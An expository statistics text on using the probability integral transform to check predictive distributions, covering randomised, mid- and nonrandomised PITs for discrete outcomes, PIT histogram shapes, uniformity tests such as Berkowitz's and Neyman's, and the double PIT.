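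C is unique for continuous variables but not for discrete ones, because the equation fixes C only at levels that the separate cdfs reach. The freedom in choosing C comes from the Vᵢ. The proof requires each Vᵢ to be uniform and all of them together to be independent of the data, but they need not be independent of one another. Faugeras and Rüschendorf point out that the joint distribution of the Vᵢ can be any copula.

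Hofert's *Exploring Empirical Copulas* demonstrates this with two dependent yes-or-no variables, which take the value 0 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25. Lines at these two levels divide the unit square into four rectangles, one for each pair of outcomes. If the variables use independent random numbers, the points (U₁, U₂) fill each rectangle evenly. If they share a single V, the points all lie on the rectangles' diagonals. Each rectangle holds the same proportion of points either way, so both copulas reproduce the joint distribution of the data, and we cannot use the data to choose between them. Inside the square, Sklar's equation determines the copula only at the point where the four rectangles meet.

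Independent random numbers are the natural choice because they add no dependence. The resulting uniforms have the multilinear or checkerboard copula (Genest, Nešlehová and Rémillard, 2014, *On the empirical multilinear copula process for count data*), which spreads probability evenly within each cell. If the original variables are independent, so are these uniforms. Using the same V for both would make even two unrelated variables appear to move together.

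## How do the transformed values show bias or a wrong spread?

Analysts usually examine PIT values by plotting a histogram. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into equal bins, typically 10 or 20, and count the values in each. If the predictive distributions are right, the bins should hold about the same number. With 1,000 independent predictions and 20 bins, each bin should hold about 50 values, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 6.9, so about 95 per cent of counts should lie between 37 and 63. On average, one bin will fall outside that range by chance, so a single tall bar means little. Several neighbouring bars that are all too high or all too low are better evidence of an error.

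### Slopes, U shapes and humps

In this literature, "bias" means a systematic error in level, where outcomes tend to be higher, or lower, than predicted.

The shape of the histogram follows the density of the PIT values, which is the ratio of the true density g(x) to the forecast density f(x). Suppose a forecaster always issues the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the outcomes have a mean of 0.5. The ratio is then

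g(x)/f(x) = e^(0.5x − 0.125),

which increases with x. The PIT value also increases with x, so the histogram rises from left to right. About 22 per cent of the values exceed 0.9, instead of 10 per cent, and only 31 per cent fall below 0.5. An upward slope therefore means that the predictions are too low, and a downward slope that they are too high.

Now suppose the mean is right but the true standard deviation is 2. The ratio becomes

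g(x)/f(x) = ½ e^(3x²/8),

which is one half at x = 0 and grows without limit in both directions, so the histogram is U-shaped. The forecaster's central 90 per cent interval runs from −1.645 to 1.645, and about 41 per cent of outcomes fall outside it. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, the ratio is 2e^(−3x²/2), which peaks at x = 0 and gives a hump. In that case only about one outcome in a thousand falls outside the 90 per cent interval.

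| True distribution | PIT below 0.1 | PIT from 0.4 to 0.6 | PIT above 0.9 | Mean | Variance | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.083 | Flat |
| Mean 0.5 | 4% | 18% | 22% | 0.64 | 0.075 | Rising slope |
| Standard deviation 2 | 26% | 10% | 26% | 0.50 | 0.148 | U |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.032 | Hump |

A uniform variable on [0, 1] has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. Gneiting and Ranjan call a forecast underdispersed (too narrow) if the variance of its PIT is above 1/12 and overdispersed (too wide) if it is below.

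A U shape often means that each distribution is too narrow (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*), but a bias that changes direction can also produce one. Suppose a forecaster's standard deviation is always right, but the mean is 1.5 too low on half of all days and 1.5 too high on the other half. The histograms for the two halves slope in opposite directions and combine into a U. The 90 per cent intervals miss 44 per cent of outcomes, about as many as when the true standard deviation was 2. Widening every distribution would bring more outcomes inside the intervals but leave the mean wrong each day. If the errors follow the seasons, separate histograms for summer and winter would show the two slopes.

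The histogram also shows how often outcomes fall inside prediction intervals. With 20 bins, the middle 10 hold the outcomes inside the central 50 per cent intervals, and the middle 18 hold those inside the central 90 per cent intervals. Gneiting and colleagues examined 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. One method used normal distributions. Its 50 per cent intervals contained 55.6 per cent of outcomes, and its 90 per cent intervals contained 90.4 per cent. The inner intervals were too wide and the outer ones about right, which suggests that the normal curve was the wrong shape, because narrowing it to correct the inner intervals would have made the outer ones too narrow.

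### The same shapes with categories

For discrete outcomes, the density of the randomised PIT is a ratio of probabilities. Suppose the forecast gives category i the probability pᵢ in every case, while its true probability is qᵢ. The randomised PIT then spreads a probability of qᵢ evenly over an interval of width pᵢ, so its density there is

qᵢ / pᵢ.

In the asthma example, the model gives mild, moderate and severe attacks probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the true probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the transformed values have density 0.8 from 0 to 0.5, 1 from 0.5 to 0.8, and 1.5 from 0.8 to 1. The histogram rises in steps because attacks are more severe than predicted. If the true probabilities were 0.55, 0.2 and 0.25, the densities would be 1.1, 0.67 and 1.25, which form a U because the model gives too little probability to mild and severe attacks.

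When every patient gets the same forecast, the histogram's steps only compare observed with predicted frequencies, and extra bins add no information. The histogram is more useful when forecasts differ between patients, because it can combine hundreds of different forecasts in one plot. The density at each point u is then the average of qᵢ/pᵢ over the patients, where i is the category whose interval contains u for that patient.

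The mean of the randomised PIT in the first case is the sum of the interval midpoints weighted by the true probabilities:

0.4 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.565.

This is also the probability that a real attack is more severe than one drawn from the model, with ties counted as half.

Whether an excess of 0.065 over one half is distinguishable from chance depends on the number of patients. If the model is right, the mean of n independent values has a standard error of 0.289/√n. With 25 patients this is 0.058, so an excess of 0.065 could easily be chance. With 100 patients it is 0.029 and the excess is 2.25 standard errors, enough to reject the model at the 5 per cent level. With 1,000 patients the excess is more than seven standard errors. Because the observed mean varies from sample to sample, a study of 76 patients would have only about an even chance of rejecting the model if the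 true excess is 0.065. An 80 per cent chance requires about 157 patients.

### Tests of uniformity

A test of the mean detects slopes but largely misses U shapes and humps. As Berkowitz (1999) explains in *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models*, if the forecast and true densities are both symmetric about the same centre, the PIT values are symmetric about one half, so their mean is one half however wrong the spread is. A U shape does make the sample mean more variable, so Berkowitz's conclusion that the test has no power against such errors is slightly too strong. When the true standard deviation is 2, a 5 per cent test of the mean rejects about 14 per cent of the time, but collecting more data does not raise that figure.

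The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest vertical gap between the cdf of the PIT values and the diagonal that represents uniformity. The Cramér–von Mises test squares the gap at every point and averages the result, so a moderate gap counts for more when it extends over a long stretch. Both can detect any departure from uniformity in a large enough sample, but they are more sensitive to slopes than to U shapes. In the earlier normal examples, the largest gap is 0.20 when the mean is wrong by 0.5 and only 0.16 when the standard deviation is wrong by a factor of two. A slope makes the gap build up in one direction across much of the interval. In a U shape, the excess of low values lifts the cdf above the diagonal, but the shortage in the middle brings it back to the diagonal at 0.5.

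Bera and Ghosh note that both tests give little weight to more complicated departures, whereas Neyman's smooth test weights all of its components equally. The Cramér–von Mises statistic can be written as a weighted sum of squared components based on cosine curves with one, two, three or more half-waves across the interval, with weights in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The first curve resembles a slope and the second a U or a hump, so a U gets a quarter of the weight of a slope.

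Neyman's components correspond closely to the shapes of the histogram. The first equals 12n(ȳ − ½)², where ȳ is the mean PIT value, so it is the square of the number of standard errors between the mean and one half. The second compares the average squared distance from one half with 1/12, so it detects a wrong spread. The third responds to lopsidedness. The fourth uses the W-shaped curve

π₄(y) = 210(y − ½)⁴ − 45(y − ½)² + 9/8,

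which is high in the middle and at both ends.

Each component averages 1 if the model is right. With 50 observations, a mean wrong by 0.5 raises the first component to about 12 on average and the second to only about 2. If the true standard deviation is 2 rather than the model's 1, the first averages about 2 and the second about 39. The components therefore distinguish the two errors. Together they are also much larger for the wrong standard deviation than for the wrong mean, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is smaller.

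The analyst must choose how many components to include. Too few can miss an unusual shape, while each extra one raises the threshold for significance, which at the 5 per cent level is 6.0 with two components and 9.5 with four. Neyman thought analysts would seldom need more than four. According to Bera and Ghosh, later studies found that two usually suffice for errors of location and scale. A rule that penalises each additional component can also choose the number from the data. Inglot and Ledwina (1996), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Data-Driven Neyman's Tests for Uniformity*, proved that in large samples a test using such a rule is as efficient, for a large class of small departures, as the best test designed for each particular departure.

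### Diebold, Gunther and Tay: from tests to pictures

In the 1990s, economists mostly evaluated forecasts of a single number, although banks had begun to need forecasts of the whole distribution of possible gains and losses. *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1998) introduced many economists to the PIT as a way of judging such forecasts.

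People who use forecasts may disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better. For example, the true distribution may be standard normal, while one forecast has the right mean but twice the right standard deviation, and another has the right standard deviation but a mean of 1. Someone who needs only the mean will prefer the first. Someone who needs the average squared outcome will prefer the second, because the true value is 1, the second forecast implies 2, and the first implies 4. No ranking of wrong forecasts can satisfy every user. But the true distribution is at least as good a forecast as any other for all of them, so it makes sense to ask whether the forecasts are correct.

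If one-step-ahead forecasts are correct, their PIT values are uniform and independent. Diebold and colleagues thought that formal tests such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov would be of little use alone, because a forecaster cannot tell from a rejection what to fix. They recommended a histogram with a confidence band for each bin, together with correlograms, which plot the correlation between values one day apart, two days apart and so on. They drew correlograms for the PIT values' deviations from their mean and for the second, third and fourth powers of those deviations. Correlation in the deviations suggests that the forecasts miss a predictable movement in the level. Correlation in the squares means that extreme PIT values cluster in time, as happens when forecasts do not account for alternating calm and turbulent periods.

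They first tried the method on 8,000 simulated returns from a GARCH model, in which today's variance depends on recent variances and squared returns. The random shocks followed Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. They used the first 4,000 returns to estimate the forecasting models and the rest to evaluate four sets of forecasts:

| Forecast | Histogram | Correlation in squared deviations |
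|---|---|---|
| Standard normal every day | "Butterfly": a hump in the middle and a wing at each end | Strong |
| Long-run distribution of returns every day | Almost flat | Still present |
| GARCH with normal shocks | Slight butterfly | None evident |
| GARCH with Student's t shocks | Flat | None evident |

The butterfly shape combines a hump and a U. Compared with a normal distribution, too many returns lie near the centre and far out, and too few lie in between. Changing the standard deviation cannot correct both errors. The second forecast shows why the histogram alone is not enough, since errors on calm and turbulent days can cancel when the values are pooled.

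The real data were daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1962 to 1995. Diebold and colleagues estimated the models on 4,133 days up to the end of 1978 and evaluated them on the next 4,298. Standard normal forecasts again gave a butterfly and strong correlation in the squared deviations. A GARCH model with normal shocks, which also allowed for correlation between successive returns, removed the visible signs of neglected volatility but left a slight butterfly. Student's t shocks improved the histogram a little more. Most of the gain came from letting the variance change over time. With about 215 values expected in each of 20 bins, the 95 per cent range is roughly 28 either side, so the bands were narrow enough to show fairly small errors.

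A histogram with the wrong shape can also be used to correct a forecast. Since the PIT density is the true density divided by the forecast density, multiplying the forecast density by the PIT density gives the true density. In the asthma example, multiplying 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by 0.8, 1 and 1.5 gives the correct 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The forecaster has to estimate the PIT density from past outcomes, and Diebold and colleagues caution that with a small sample the corrected forecast may be worse than the original. The correction also assumes that the same errors will continue.

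Forecasts made more than one step ahead need a different test of independence. Monday's forecast for Wednesday and Tuesday's forecast for Thursday are both made before any unexpected event on Wednesday, so their PIT values can be correlated even if both forecasts are ideal. For two-day-ahead forecasts, Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting the series into odd and even days. If the forecasts are ideal, the PIT values within each half should be independent. Testing each half at the 2.5 per cent level keeps the overall chance of a false rejection at or below 5 per cent.

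### Berkowitz's test on normal scores

Bera and Ghosh like the graphical method for its simplicity, but point out that nobody knows how often it would lead an analyst to reject a correct forecast or accept a wrong one. Berkowitz wanted a formal test that banks and regulators could use with only about 100 observations. One existing test, based on the largest gaps above and below the diagonal, needed about 1,000.

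Berkowitz converts each PIT value u to a normal score, z = Φ⁻¹(u), as Dunn and Smyth had done for residuals. If the forecasts are correct, the scores are independent and standard normal. The test compares this with a model in which they may have another mean μ and variance, and each may depend on the one before:

zₜ − μ = ρ(zₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ.

Correct forecasts require μ = 0, ρ = 0 and a variance of 1 for the random term ε. The test statistic is twice the difference between the maximum log-likelihood of this model and the log-likelihood with those three values imposed. If the forecasts are correct, it is chi-squared with 3 degrees of freedom for large samples. The estimates also show the kind of error. In the earlier examples with a standard normal forecast, the score equals the outcome, so μ is 0.5 in the first example and the standard deviation of the scores is 2 in the second.

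Berkowitz tried the test on simulated portfolios of call options, which are rights to buy a share at a fixed price. One risk model used a common shortcut, approximating an option's value by a straight line. With 100 observations, the test rejected this model 88 per cent of the time. The conventional check, which counts how often losses exceed a threshold that they should exceed 5 per cent of the time, never rejected it. Berkowitz's test uses the position of every outcome in its forecast distribution, whereas the conventional check uses only whether each loss crossed the threshold. Berkowitz's test also rejected correct models between 7 and 11 per cent of the time instead of 5. It was less powerful against the subtler error of ignoring changes in volatility, and rejected a model with this error only about 46 per cent of the time even with 250 observations.

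The test soon spread beyond banking. Mitchell and Hall (2005), in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*, called it widely used and applied a closely related measure to the inflation forecasts of the Bank of England and a British research institute. Wang and Rachev (2025), in *Neural Lévy SDE for State-Dependent Risk and Density Forecasting*, list it among the standard checks on models of financial returns.

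The test examines only the mean, variance and first-order correlation of the scores, although Berkowitz expected it to have power against very general errors. Suppose the forecast is standard normal and the outcomes are independent and spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1, so the test would seldom reject the forecast, however large the sample. Yet no PIT value would fall below 0.04 or above 0.96, and the density just inside those limits would be more than four times that in the middle. A histogram with enough bins would clearly show the error, and a smooth test with four components would detect it given enough data.

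Skewed outcomes and fat tails matter more in finance. Dowd's *A moments-based procedure for evaluating risk forecasting models* finds that the test is poor at detecting either in the normal scores. *Evaluating Risk Models with Likelihood Ratio Tests* describes three cases, all important to risk managers, in which such tests miss incorrect forecasts, and recommends combining them with other diagnostics. Ghalanos's *BerkowitzTest* function for R therefore also reports a Jarque–Bera test, which checks whether the scores have the skewness and tail weight of a normal distribution.

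## Can discrete predictions be checked without added random numbers?

If the model is right, the randomised PIT is exactly uniform, but each value depends partly on an added random number. Suppose the asthma model gives each of 100 patients probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for a mild, moderate or severe attack, and 40 attacks are mild, 30 moderate and 30 severe. The mean of the randomised values is then, on average, 2.25 standard errors above one half. This figure varies between draws of the random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.37, and in about 22 per cent of draws it falls below the 1.96 needed to reject the model at the 5 per cent level. Two analysts who drew different random numbers for the same data and model would therefore disagree on whether to reject it about a third of the time.

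The noise also reduces the test's power, because it adds variation unrelated to the model. Kheifets and Velasco (2018) raise both objections in *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models*.

The simplest response is to repeat the draw and report the variation, as Dunn and Smyth did with their four plots. Here the analyst would report that 78 per cent of draws reject the model. It is hard to know what to do with that result, so the next step is to average over the draws. Averaging each patient's values of U gives the midpoint of the interval for the observed category. Averaging the histograms gives a histogram that spreads each patient's contribution evenly over that interval. With enough draws neither result depends on chance, and simple formulas give both without any drawing.

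### The mid-PIT and the mid-p value

The midpoint of the interval is the mid-PIT,

(F(x−) + F(x))/2.

For the asthma model, the midpoint is 0.25 for a mild attack, 0.65 for a moderate one and 0.9 for a severe one. If the model is right, its mean is one half, because each midpoint is the average of U within that category and U averages one half overall.

The variance is smaller than the 1/12 of a uniform variable. Within a category of probability p, U is uniform on an interval of length p, so its variance there is p²/12. Weighting this by the probability of the category and summing gives Σp³/12, which is the part of the variance that comes from V. Without it, the variance is

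(1 − Σp³)/12,

or 0.070 for the asthma model instead of 0.083. A test of the mean that uses this smaller variance puts the 100 patients 2.46 standard errors above one half, every time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true excess of 0.065, a study needs about 133 patients rather than the 157 it needs with the randomised values.

However, the mid-PIT is not uniform, even for a perfect model. In the asthma example, no value can fall below 0.25, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is always at least 0.25. With 30 or more patients, a test using the usual tables would reject a correct model every time. An analyst who compares the variance with 1/12 would also conclude that a correct forecast was too wide. The problem is smaller when there are many categories, since Σp³ is then close to zero.

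*Factor copula models for non-Gaussian longitudinal data* (2024) uses the mid-PIT as a residual for repeated measurements on the same people. It applies Rosenblatt's transformation to each person's measurements in order, takes the midpoint if the measurements are discrete, and plots the quantiles of the residuals against their expected values.

The corresponding quantity for significance tests is the mid-p value, which the Australian statistician H. O. Lancaster proposed in 1961. It counts only half the probability of the observed result:

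P(T > t) + ½ P(T = t).

The mid-p value for four heads in five tosses of a fair coin is 0.031 + 0.078 = 0.109, compared with an ordinary p-value of 0.1875. Mid-p values largely fix Fisher's method for combining tests. Under a true null hypothesis, a mid-p value from five tosses adds an average of 1.92 to Fisher's statistic, close to the ideal 2, while an ordinary p-value adds 1.31. If twenty coins, each tossed five times, had a 60 per cent chance of landing heads, the statistic would average 54.9 with mid-p values and 39.7 with ordinary ones. The threshold is 55.8, so the test would detect the effect a little under half the time with mid-p values, but would have little chance of detecting it with ordinary ones.

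However, a test based on mid-p values can exceed its stated error rate. At the 11 per cent level, it would reject fairness after four or five heads in five tosses, which a fair coin gives 18.75 per cent of the time.

### Residuals for ordinal outcomes

Li and Shepherd proposed a residual for ordinal data in 2012 that turns out to be the mid-PIT on another scale. *Assessing Estimation Uncertainty under Model Misspecification* (2023), which calls it the sign-based statistic, gives the definition

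r = P(Y < y) − P(Y > y),

where y is the observed category and the fitted model supplies the probabilities. The first term is F(y−) and the second is 1 − F(y), so r = F(y−) + F(y) − 1, which is twice the mid-PIT minus 1. A mild attack gives −0.5, a moderate one 0.3 and a severe one 0.8.

The residual is the average score from comparing the observed outcome with new outcomes drawn from the model, where each comparison scores 1 if the observed outcome is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 for a tie. It therefore depends only on the order of categories such as "mild" and "moderate", so they need no numerical distance between them. For a yes-or-no outcome coded 1 and 0, it reduces to the raw residual, which is the outcome minus its predicted probability.

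If the model is right, r has a mean of zero for every patient, so a trend in a plot of r against age, say, is evidence of an error. The spread of r is less informative. Its variance is (1 − Σp³)/3, which is 0.28 for the asthma model but only 0.09 for a patient with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The spread in a plot can therefore widen or narrow just because the predictions are more certain for some patients than others.

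Liu and Zhang introduced the surrogate residual in 2018 to get residuals with a known distribution. Many ordinal models assume that two or more thresholds divide a hidden continuous variable into the observed categories. For example, an attack counts as moderate if its hidden severity lies between the first and second thresholds. Liu and Zhang draw a value of the hidden variable from its distribution within the observed category and subtract the mean that the model predicts for that patient. In a probit model, where the hidden variable is normal with standard deviation 1, this residual is exactly standard normal if the model is right.

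The surrogate residual also uses a random draw, although it is sometimes discussed as an alternative to randomised residuals. In the probit model it is the same as Dunn and Smyth's residual. If the asthma probabilities come from such a model, the thresholds are 0 and 0.84 above the predicted mean, and the residual for a moderate attack is a draw from the standard normal distribution restricted to values between 0 and 0.84. Dunn and Smyth's residual, Φ⁻¹(U) with U uniform between 0.5 and 0.8, has the same distribution. The surrogate residual is useful because the hidden variable gives it a natural scale, but both complaints about added noise apply to it.

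### The nonrandomised PIT histogram

Czado, Gneiting and Held proposed the other kind of averaging in 2009, in *Predictive model assessment for count data*. They replace each observation x by a function of u:

- 0 if u is at most F(x−);
- (u − F(x−)) / (F(x) − F(x−)) if u is between F(x−) and F(x);
- 1 if u is at least F(x).

This is the cdf of the randomised PIT when the outcome is known and only V is still random. Averaging the functions over all n predictions gives a curve F̄(u), which should lie near the diagonal F̄(u) = u. For a histogram with J bins, the height of bin j is

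F̄(j/J) − F̄((j − 1)/J),

and each height should be near 1/J.

With ten bins, each mild attack in the asthma example adds a fifth of an observation to each of the first five bins, each moderate attack adds a third to each of the three bins between 0.5 and 0.8, and each severe attack adds a half to each of the last two. The 40 mild, 30 moderate and 30 severe attacks therefore put 8 observations in each of the first five bins, 10 in each of the next three and 15 in each of the last two, whereas a correct model would average 10 in every bin. The histogram rises in the same steps as the randomised one, but without the random scatter.

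Czado, Gneiting and Held applied the method to regression models for patent counts and to forecasts of larynx cancer counts in Germany. The cancer forecasts came from Bayesian age-period-cohort models, which explain disease rates by people's age, the calendar period and their year of birth. Besides the histogram, Czado and colleagues used diagrams that compare average predicted frequencies with observed ones, and proper scoring rules, which are penalties that a forecaster minimises on average by stating the true distribution.

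The histogram is easy to draw in R. Paul and Meyer's code in the package *surveillance* needs only the counts, the predictive cdfs and the number of bins. Each cdf must return 0 at −1, since the interval for a count of zero starts at F(−1). Another function, *pit_histogram_sample*, offers both the nonrandomised and the randomised version.

Significance tests are harder, because each observation now contributes a curve, and standard tests of uniformity expect n independent numbers. Their tables would also be wrong for F̄. With n independent uniform numbers, the proportion at or below u has variance u(1 − u)/n. The variance of F̄(u) is smaller by

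(F(k) − u)(u − F(k−)) / (F(k) − F(k−)),

divided by n, where k is the category whose interval contains u. For the asthma model at u = 0.25, this cuts the variance from 0.1875/n to 0.0625/n. At u = 0.5, where two intervals meet, it makes no difference. The distribution of the largest gap between F̄ and the diagonal therefore depends on the model's own probabilities, so no single table can serve for every model.

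The same point affects confidence bands. *Probability Integral Transform Based Model Assessment Procedure* documents a function for time series of counts that uses a standard chi-squared test to add intervals to the histogram. The test assumes that each observation falls wholly in one bin. With 100 asthma patients, the share in the first of ten bins would then have a standard deviation of 0.03, but in the nonrandomised histogram it is actually 0.01. The intervals are therefore three times too wide for that bin, and quite large errors would go undetected.

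One way round this is to inspect the histogram visually and use a different method for the formal test. In *Calibration tests for count data*, Wei and Held (2014) base their tests on proper scoring rules. In their simulations, the tests had error rates close to the intended level and enough power to detect miscalibrated forecasts. They illustrate the approach with weekly cases of meningococcal disease in Germany from 2001 to 2006.

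### Reporting the whole interval

In 2005, Geyer and Meeden suggested reporting every value that a discrete test's randomised p-value could take. Their fuzzy p-value for four heads in five tosses is the uniform distribution from 0.031 to 0.1875. About 44 per cent of that distribution lies below 0.10, so the randomised test at the 10 per cent level would reject with probability 0.44. The two contain the same information, but the fuzzy version leaves out the final random draw, so anyone with the same data gets the same answer.

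Someone who has to approve or refuse a drug still needs a rule for turning an answer of 0.44 into a decision. This matters less for checking a model, and the nonrandomised histogram can be read as an average of fuzzy values, one for each prediction.

### How much power does the noise cost?

Kheifets and Velasco turned the averaged curve into a formal test for ordinal and count data, including time series. They measure its distance from the diagonal with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov or Cramér–von Mises statistic. To find the critical value, they generate new outcomes from the fitted model, refit the model to them, recompute the statistic, and repeat this many times. This simulation does use random numbers, but their effect on the test result shrinks as the number of simulated series grows, unlike the effect of drawing a single V for each observation.

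Their argument about power rests on variance. Suppose an analyst draws M random numbers for each observation and averages the resulting sample cdfs. If the model is right, the variance of the average at any u is

(1/M) × (variance with one draw) + (1 − 1/M) × (variance with no random numbers).

At u = 0.25 in the asthma example, the variance is 0.1875/n with one draw, 0.0675/n with 25 draws and 0.0625/n for the nonrandomised curve. All three methods estimate the same curve, whether the model is right or wrong, so a given error is easiest to see with the nonrandomised curve, which has the smallest variance.

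Pooling all predictions into one curve can hide errors in timing. Kheifets and Velasco therefore also multiply each month's function, evaluated at u₁, by the previous month's, evaluated at u₂. If the model is right, the product averages u₁u₂. A different average suggests the model leaves out some dependence between neighbouring months.

They tried the tests on the interest-rate decisions of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in 204 months from 1990 to 2006. The outcome had four ordered categories, from a cut of more than a quarter of a percentage point to a rise of at least a quarter. The models predicted each decision from inflation and economic activity but ignored the previous decision. The nonrandomised tests based on the product of neighbouring months rejected all of these models, with p-values of 0.003 or less. The same tests with one random draw gave p-values between 0.08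 and 0.80, so they rejected none at the 5 per cent level.

Simulated data, in which decisions really did depend on the previous one, show that this was no accident of the draw. The table gives how often the Cramér–von Mises version rejected the wrong model at the 5 per cent level, across four choices of the measure of economic activity:

| Version of the test | 100 months | 200 months |
|---|---|---|
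| One random draw | 22.5–34.2% | 22.9–41.5% |
| Average of 25 draws | 82.7–91.1% | 91.6–98.5% |
| Average of 50 draws | 84.1–92.3% | 93.6–99.3% |
| No random numbers | 88.1–92.8% | 95.8–99.5% |

With 100 months of data, the nonrandomised test rejected a correct model between 5 and 8 per cent of the time, so its slightly high error rate explains very little of the difference in power. An analyst who prefers the randomised PIT can recover nearly all the lost power by averaging over repeated draws, and most of the gain comes from the first 25.

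The loss is so large here partly because V adds variance to each month's value but no covariance between months. This multiplies the correlation between neighbouring mid-PIT values by roughly 1 − Σp³, which is 0.49 for probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Halving a correlation roughly quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it. For the asthma probabilities the factor is 0.84, so the loss would be much smaller.

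Removing the random numbers does not help detect every error. In the simulations, no test, with or without random numbers, could reliably tell a probit model from a logit model, which has a slightly different curve linking the predictors to the probabilities.

### Using the levels that the cdf does reach

All the methods so far start from the interval between F(x−) and F(x). Yang (2019), in *Diagnostics for Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes*, instead uses F(Y) itself and asks for which values of s the equality P(F(Y) ≤ s) = s holds, as it would for a continuous outcome. For a discrete outcome, it holds whenever s is a value the cdf takes, but fails for most other values of s. In the asthma model, the cdf takes the values 0.5 and 0.8 (and 1, where the equality holds trivially).

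If the predictions depend on a continuous covariate such as age, the levels differ from patient to patient. For almost any s, some patients will then have a cdf with a level close to s. Yang gives those patients most of the weight and computes the weighted share whose F(Y) is at or below that level. Plotted against s, this share should follow the diagonal. For a yes-or-no outcome, the method reduces to the familiar check of how often the event happened among cases with a predicted probability near s.

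Yang developed the curve because the usual deviance residuals are only approximately normal for discrete data. The error depends on how coarse the outcome is, for example on how low the average count is, and a larger sample does not remove it. Yang's curve converges to the diagonal under a correct model, even for yes-or-no outcomes, but it needs at least one continuous covariate. The analyst must also choose a width, which sets how close to s is close enough. Yang proposes the width that brings the curve nearest to the diagonal, which biases the choice in the model's favour.

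### The double PIT

In 2024 Yang proposed a different solution for count data, the double PIT. It accepts that F(Y) is not uniform, works out what distribution it should have, and transforms it a second time with the cdf of that distribution. Resin and colleagues extend the idea to all outcomes that are real numbers. They define

H(α) = the average, over all forecasts F, of P(F(Y*) ≤ α),

where Y* is an imaginary outcome drawn from F itself. For a single discrete forecast, P(F(Y*) ≤ α) is simply the highest level of F that does not exceed α, or 0 if there is none. Suppose, for instance, that a third of patients each get the forecasts (½, ¼, ¼), (¼, ½, ¼) and (¼, ¼, ½) for mild, moderate and severe attacks. At α = ½ the highest levels reached are ½, ¼ and ½, so H(½) is their average, 5/12.

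The double PIT value of an observation is H(F(Y)). A forecast is double PIT calibrated if F(Y) has the cdf H. When F(Y) is continuously distributed, this holds if and only if H(F(Y)) is uniform. The equivalence follows from the theorem for continuous variables and its converse, with F(Y) in place of X.

The double PIT works only if F(Y) is continuously distributed. If every patient gets the same forecast of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then F(Y) takes only the values 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and the second transform, H, leaves them unchanged. If the forecasts for a count vary smoothly with age, F(Y) can take any value between 0 and 1, and the double PIT is uniform under a correct model without any random numbers. Variation between forecasts takes the place of V in the randomised PIT. However, each value depends on the whole collection of forecasts, so adding new patients to a study changes the double PIT values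 of the existing ones.

A finite number of categories causes a further complication. The cdf equals 1 at the highest category whatever the forecast, so every severe attack gives F(Y) = 1, and F(Y) cannot be continuous. Resin and colleagues therefore split the check into two parts. First, the share of outcomes below the top category must equal the average probability that the forecasts gave to it; call this γ. Second, among those outcomes, H(F(Y)) must be uniform between 0 and γ. (This assumes that the top category always has some probability and that F(Y) is continuously distributed among the other outcomes.)

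The first part, the comparison of totals, is easy to forget, but in their example it is the only part that reveals that the forecasts are wrong. A forecaster gives the lower of two categories a probability W, which varies uniformly between 0 and ½, but that category actually occurs with probability 2W. Here H(α) = α² for α up to ½, and among the cases in the lower category, H(F(Y)) is uniform between 0 and ¼. Yet the category occurs half the time, while the forecasts give it an average probability of ¼.

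### Does the double PIT find the same errors?

Forecasts are probabilistically calibrated if their randomised PIT is uniform over all predictions taken together. For continuous outcomes, this is equivalent to double PIT calibration. The two are also equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes, where each holds exactly when the event happens as often as predicted at every stated probability. With three or more categories, neither implies the other, as Resin and colleagues prove with two examples.

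The first example uses the three forecasts above, each for a third of patients:

| Forecast (mild, moderate, severe) | True probabilities |
|---|---|
| ½, ¼, ¼ | 0, ¼, ¾ |
| ¼, ½, ¼ | ¼, ½, ¼ |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | ¼, ¾, 0 |

Two of the three forecasts are badly wrong. Under the first, a mild attack is the most likely outcome, but it never happens. Even so, F(Y) has exactly the distribution it should have. For example, F(Y) equals ½ when there is a mild attack under the first forecast or a moderate attack under the third. The forecasts imply that these two cases together make up a quarter of the total, and they do, because the surplus of moderate attacks offsets the missing mild ones.

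The randomised PIT separates those two cases because it spreads the values for a mild attack over the interval from 0 to ½ and those for a moderate one over the interval from ¼ to ½. In a histogram with four bins, the bars are 0.67, 1.33, 0.67 and 1.33 times their correct height. With 300 patients, the bins would hold about 50, 100, 50 and 100 values instead of 75 each, and these differences are too large to attribute to chance. The nonrandomised histogram has the same expected heights, so it would show the error too.

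In the second example, by contrast, F(Y) reveals errors that the randomised PIT does not. Six equally common forecasts for three categories are all wrong in some respect. One, for instance, gives the lowest category a probability of 40 per cent when the true figure is 60. These errors cancel in the randomised PIT, which is exactly uniform, but not quite in F(Y). According to the forecasts, F(Y) should be at most 0.4 in 26.7 per cent of cases, but the true figure is 25 per cent.

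So the double PIT can detect an error that the randomised PIT cannot, although the error makes only a small difference in this example. A test of that one difference would need about 5,500 predictions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

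## Does the method need categories with a natural order?

The transform needs some order, because a cdf adds up probabilities from the lowest category to the highest, but the order can be arbitrary. If the predictive distribution is correct, the randomised PIT is uniform under any order the analyst fixes before seeing the data. If the distribution is wrong, the order affects the histogram's shape and sometimes whether it shows the error.

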